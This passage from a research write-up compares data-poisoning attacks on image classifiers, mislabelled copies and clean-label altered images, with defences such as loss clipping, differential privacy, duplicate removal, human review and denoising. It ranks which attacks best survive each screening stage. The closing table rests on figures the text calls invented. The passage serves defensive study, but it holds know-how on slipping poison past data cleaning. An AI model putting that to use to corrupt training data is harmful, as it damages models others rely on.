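This fits the earlier result, in which copies still drove confidence in the correct label very low despite a cap of C = 1. That cap has no effect once the model gives the wrong label a probability above 37%. With a stricter cap of C = 0.001, accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, which means about 45% more errors. Tramèr and colleagues measured only membership inference at C = 0.001, so it is unclear whether the copies would still have changed the prediction.

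Loss clipping should affect clean-label poison less, because correctly labelled images usually have lower losses. Differentially private training is stricter, because it limits each example's gradient and adds noise. Hong and colleagues found that it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 7% with no loss of accuracy. It also cut gradient matching's success rate from 65% to 4%, but the model's accuracy was only 76%.

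Its formal guarantee on CIFAR-10 holds only if the attacker changes a single example. It could therefore cover one mislabelled copy but not 100 copies or 100 altered images. (Partition-based certificates limit influence in another way and can cover more changes.)

### Measuring strength after screening

Clean-label poisoning survives human review better than mislabelled copies do, as commonly claimed, but it probably doesn't survive denoising better. Duplicate removal is more likely to remove identical mislabelled copies than altered clean-label images, but this may not hold if the copies are varied. Researchers should therefore report an attack's strength both before and after the screening that the victim would plausibly use.

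Studies of data cleaning should also report how much clean data the screening removes. In *SAGE*, two defences each limited gradient matching to a 5% success rate at ε = 16/255, but one removed about 900 images and the other removed about 20,000, which is 40% of the training set.

The following calculation is **illustrative**. It measures each attack by the number of mislabelled copies that would have the same effect, and takes from the earlier invented results the figure of 7.5 copies for 100 altered images. It also assumes that:

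- duplicate removal keeps one of the identical copies and all of the varied ones
- reviewers miss 8.3% of mislabelled images and 86% of altered ones
- denoising removes nine tenths of the altered images' remaining effect and does nothing to copies
- varied copies work as well as exact ones, and the effect of the altered images is proportional to their number.

| Stage | 100 identical copies | 100 varied copies | 100 altered images |
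|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | 100 | 7.5 |
| After duplicate removal | 1 | 100 | 7.5 |
| After human review | 0.08 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| After denoising | 0.08 | 8.3 | 0.6 |

The 0.08 is an average. The last identical copy gets past the reviewers about one time in 12, and otherwise the attack has no effect.

The ranking depends on how far the victim takes the cleaning. Without any screening, identical and varied copies are both far stronger than the altered images. If the victim only removes duplicates, the varied copies are strongest, followed by the altered images and then the identical copies. After human review, the varied copies and the altered images are nearly equal in strength, but after denoising the varied copies are again much stronger.
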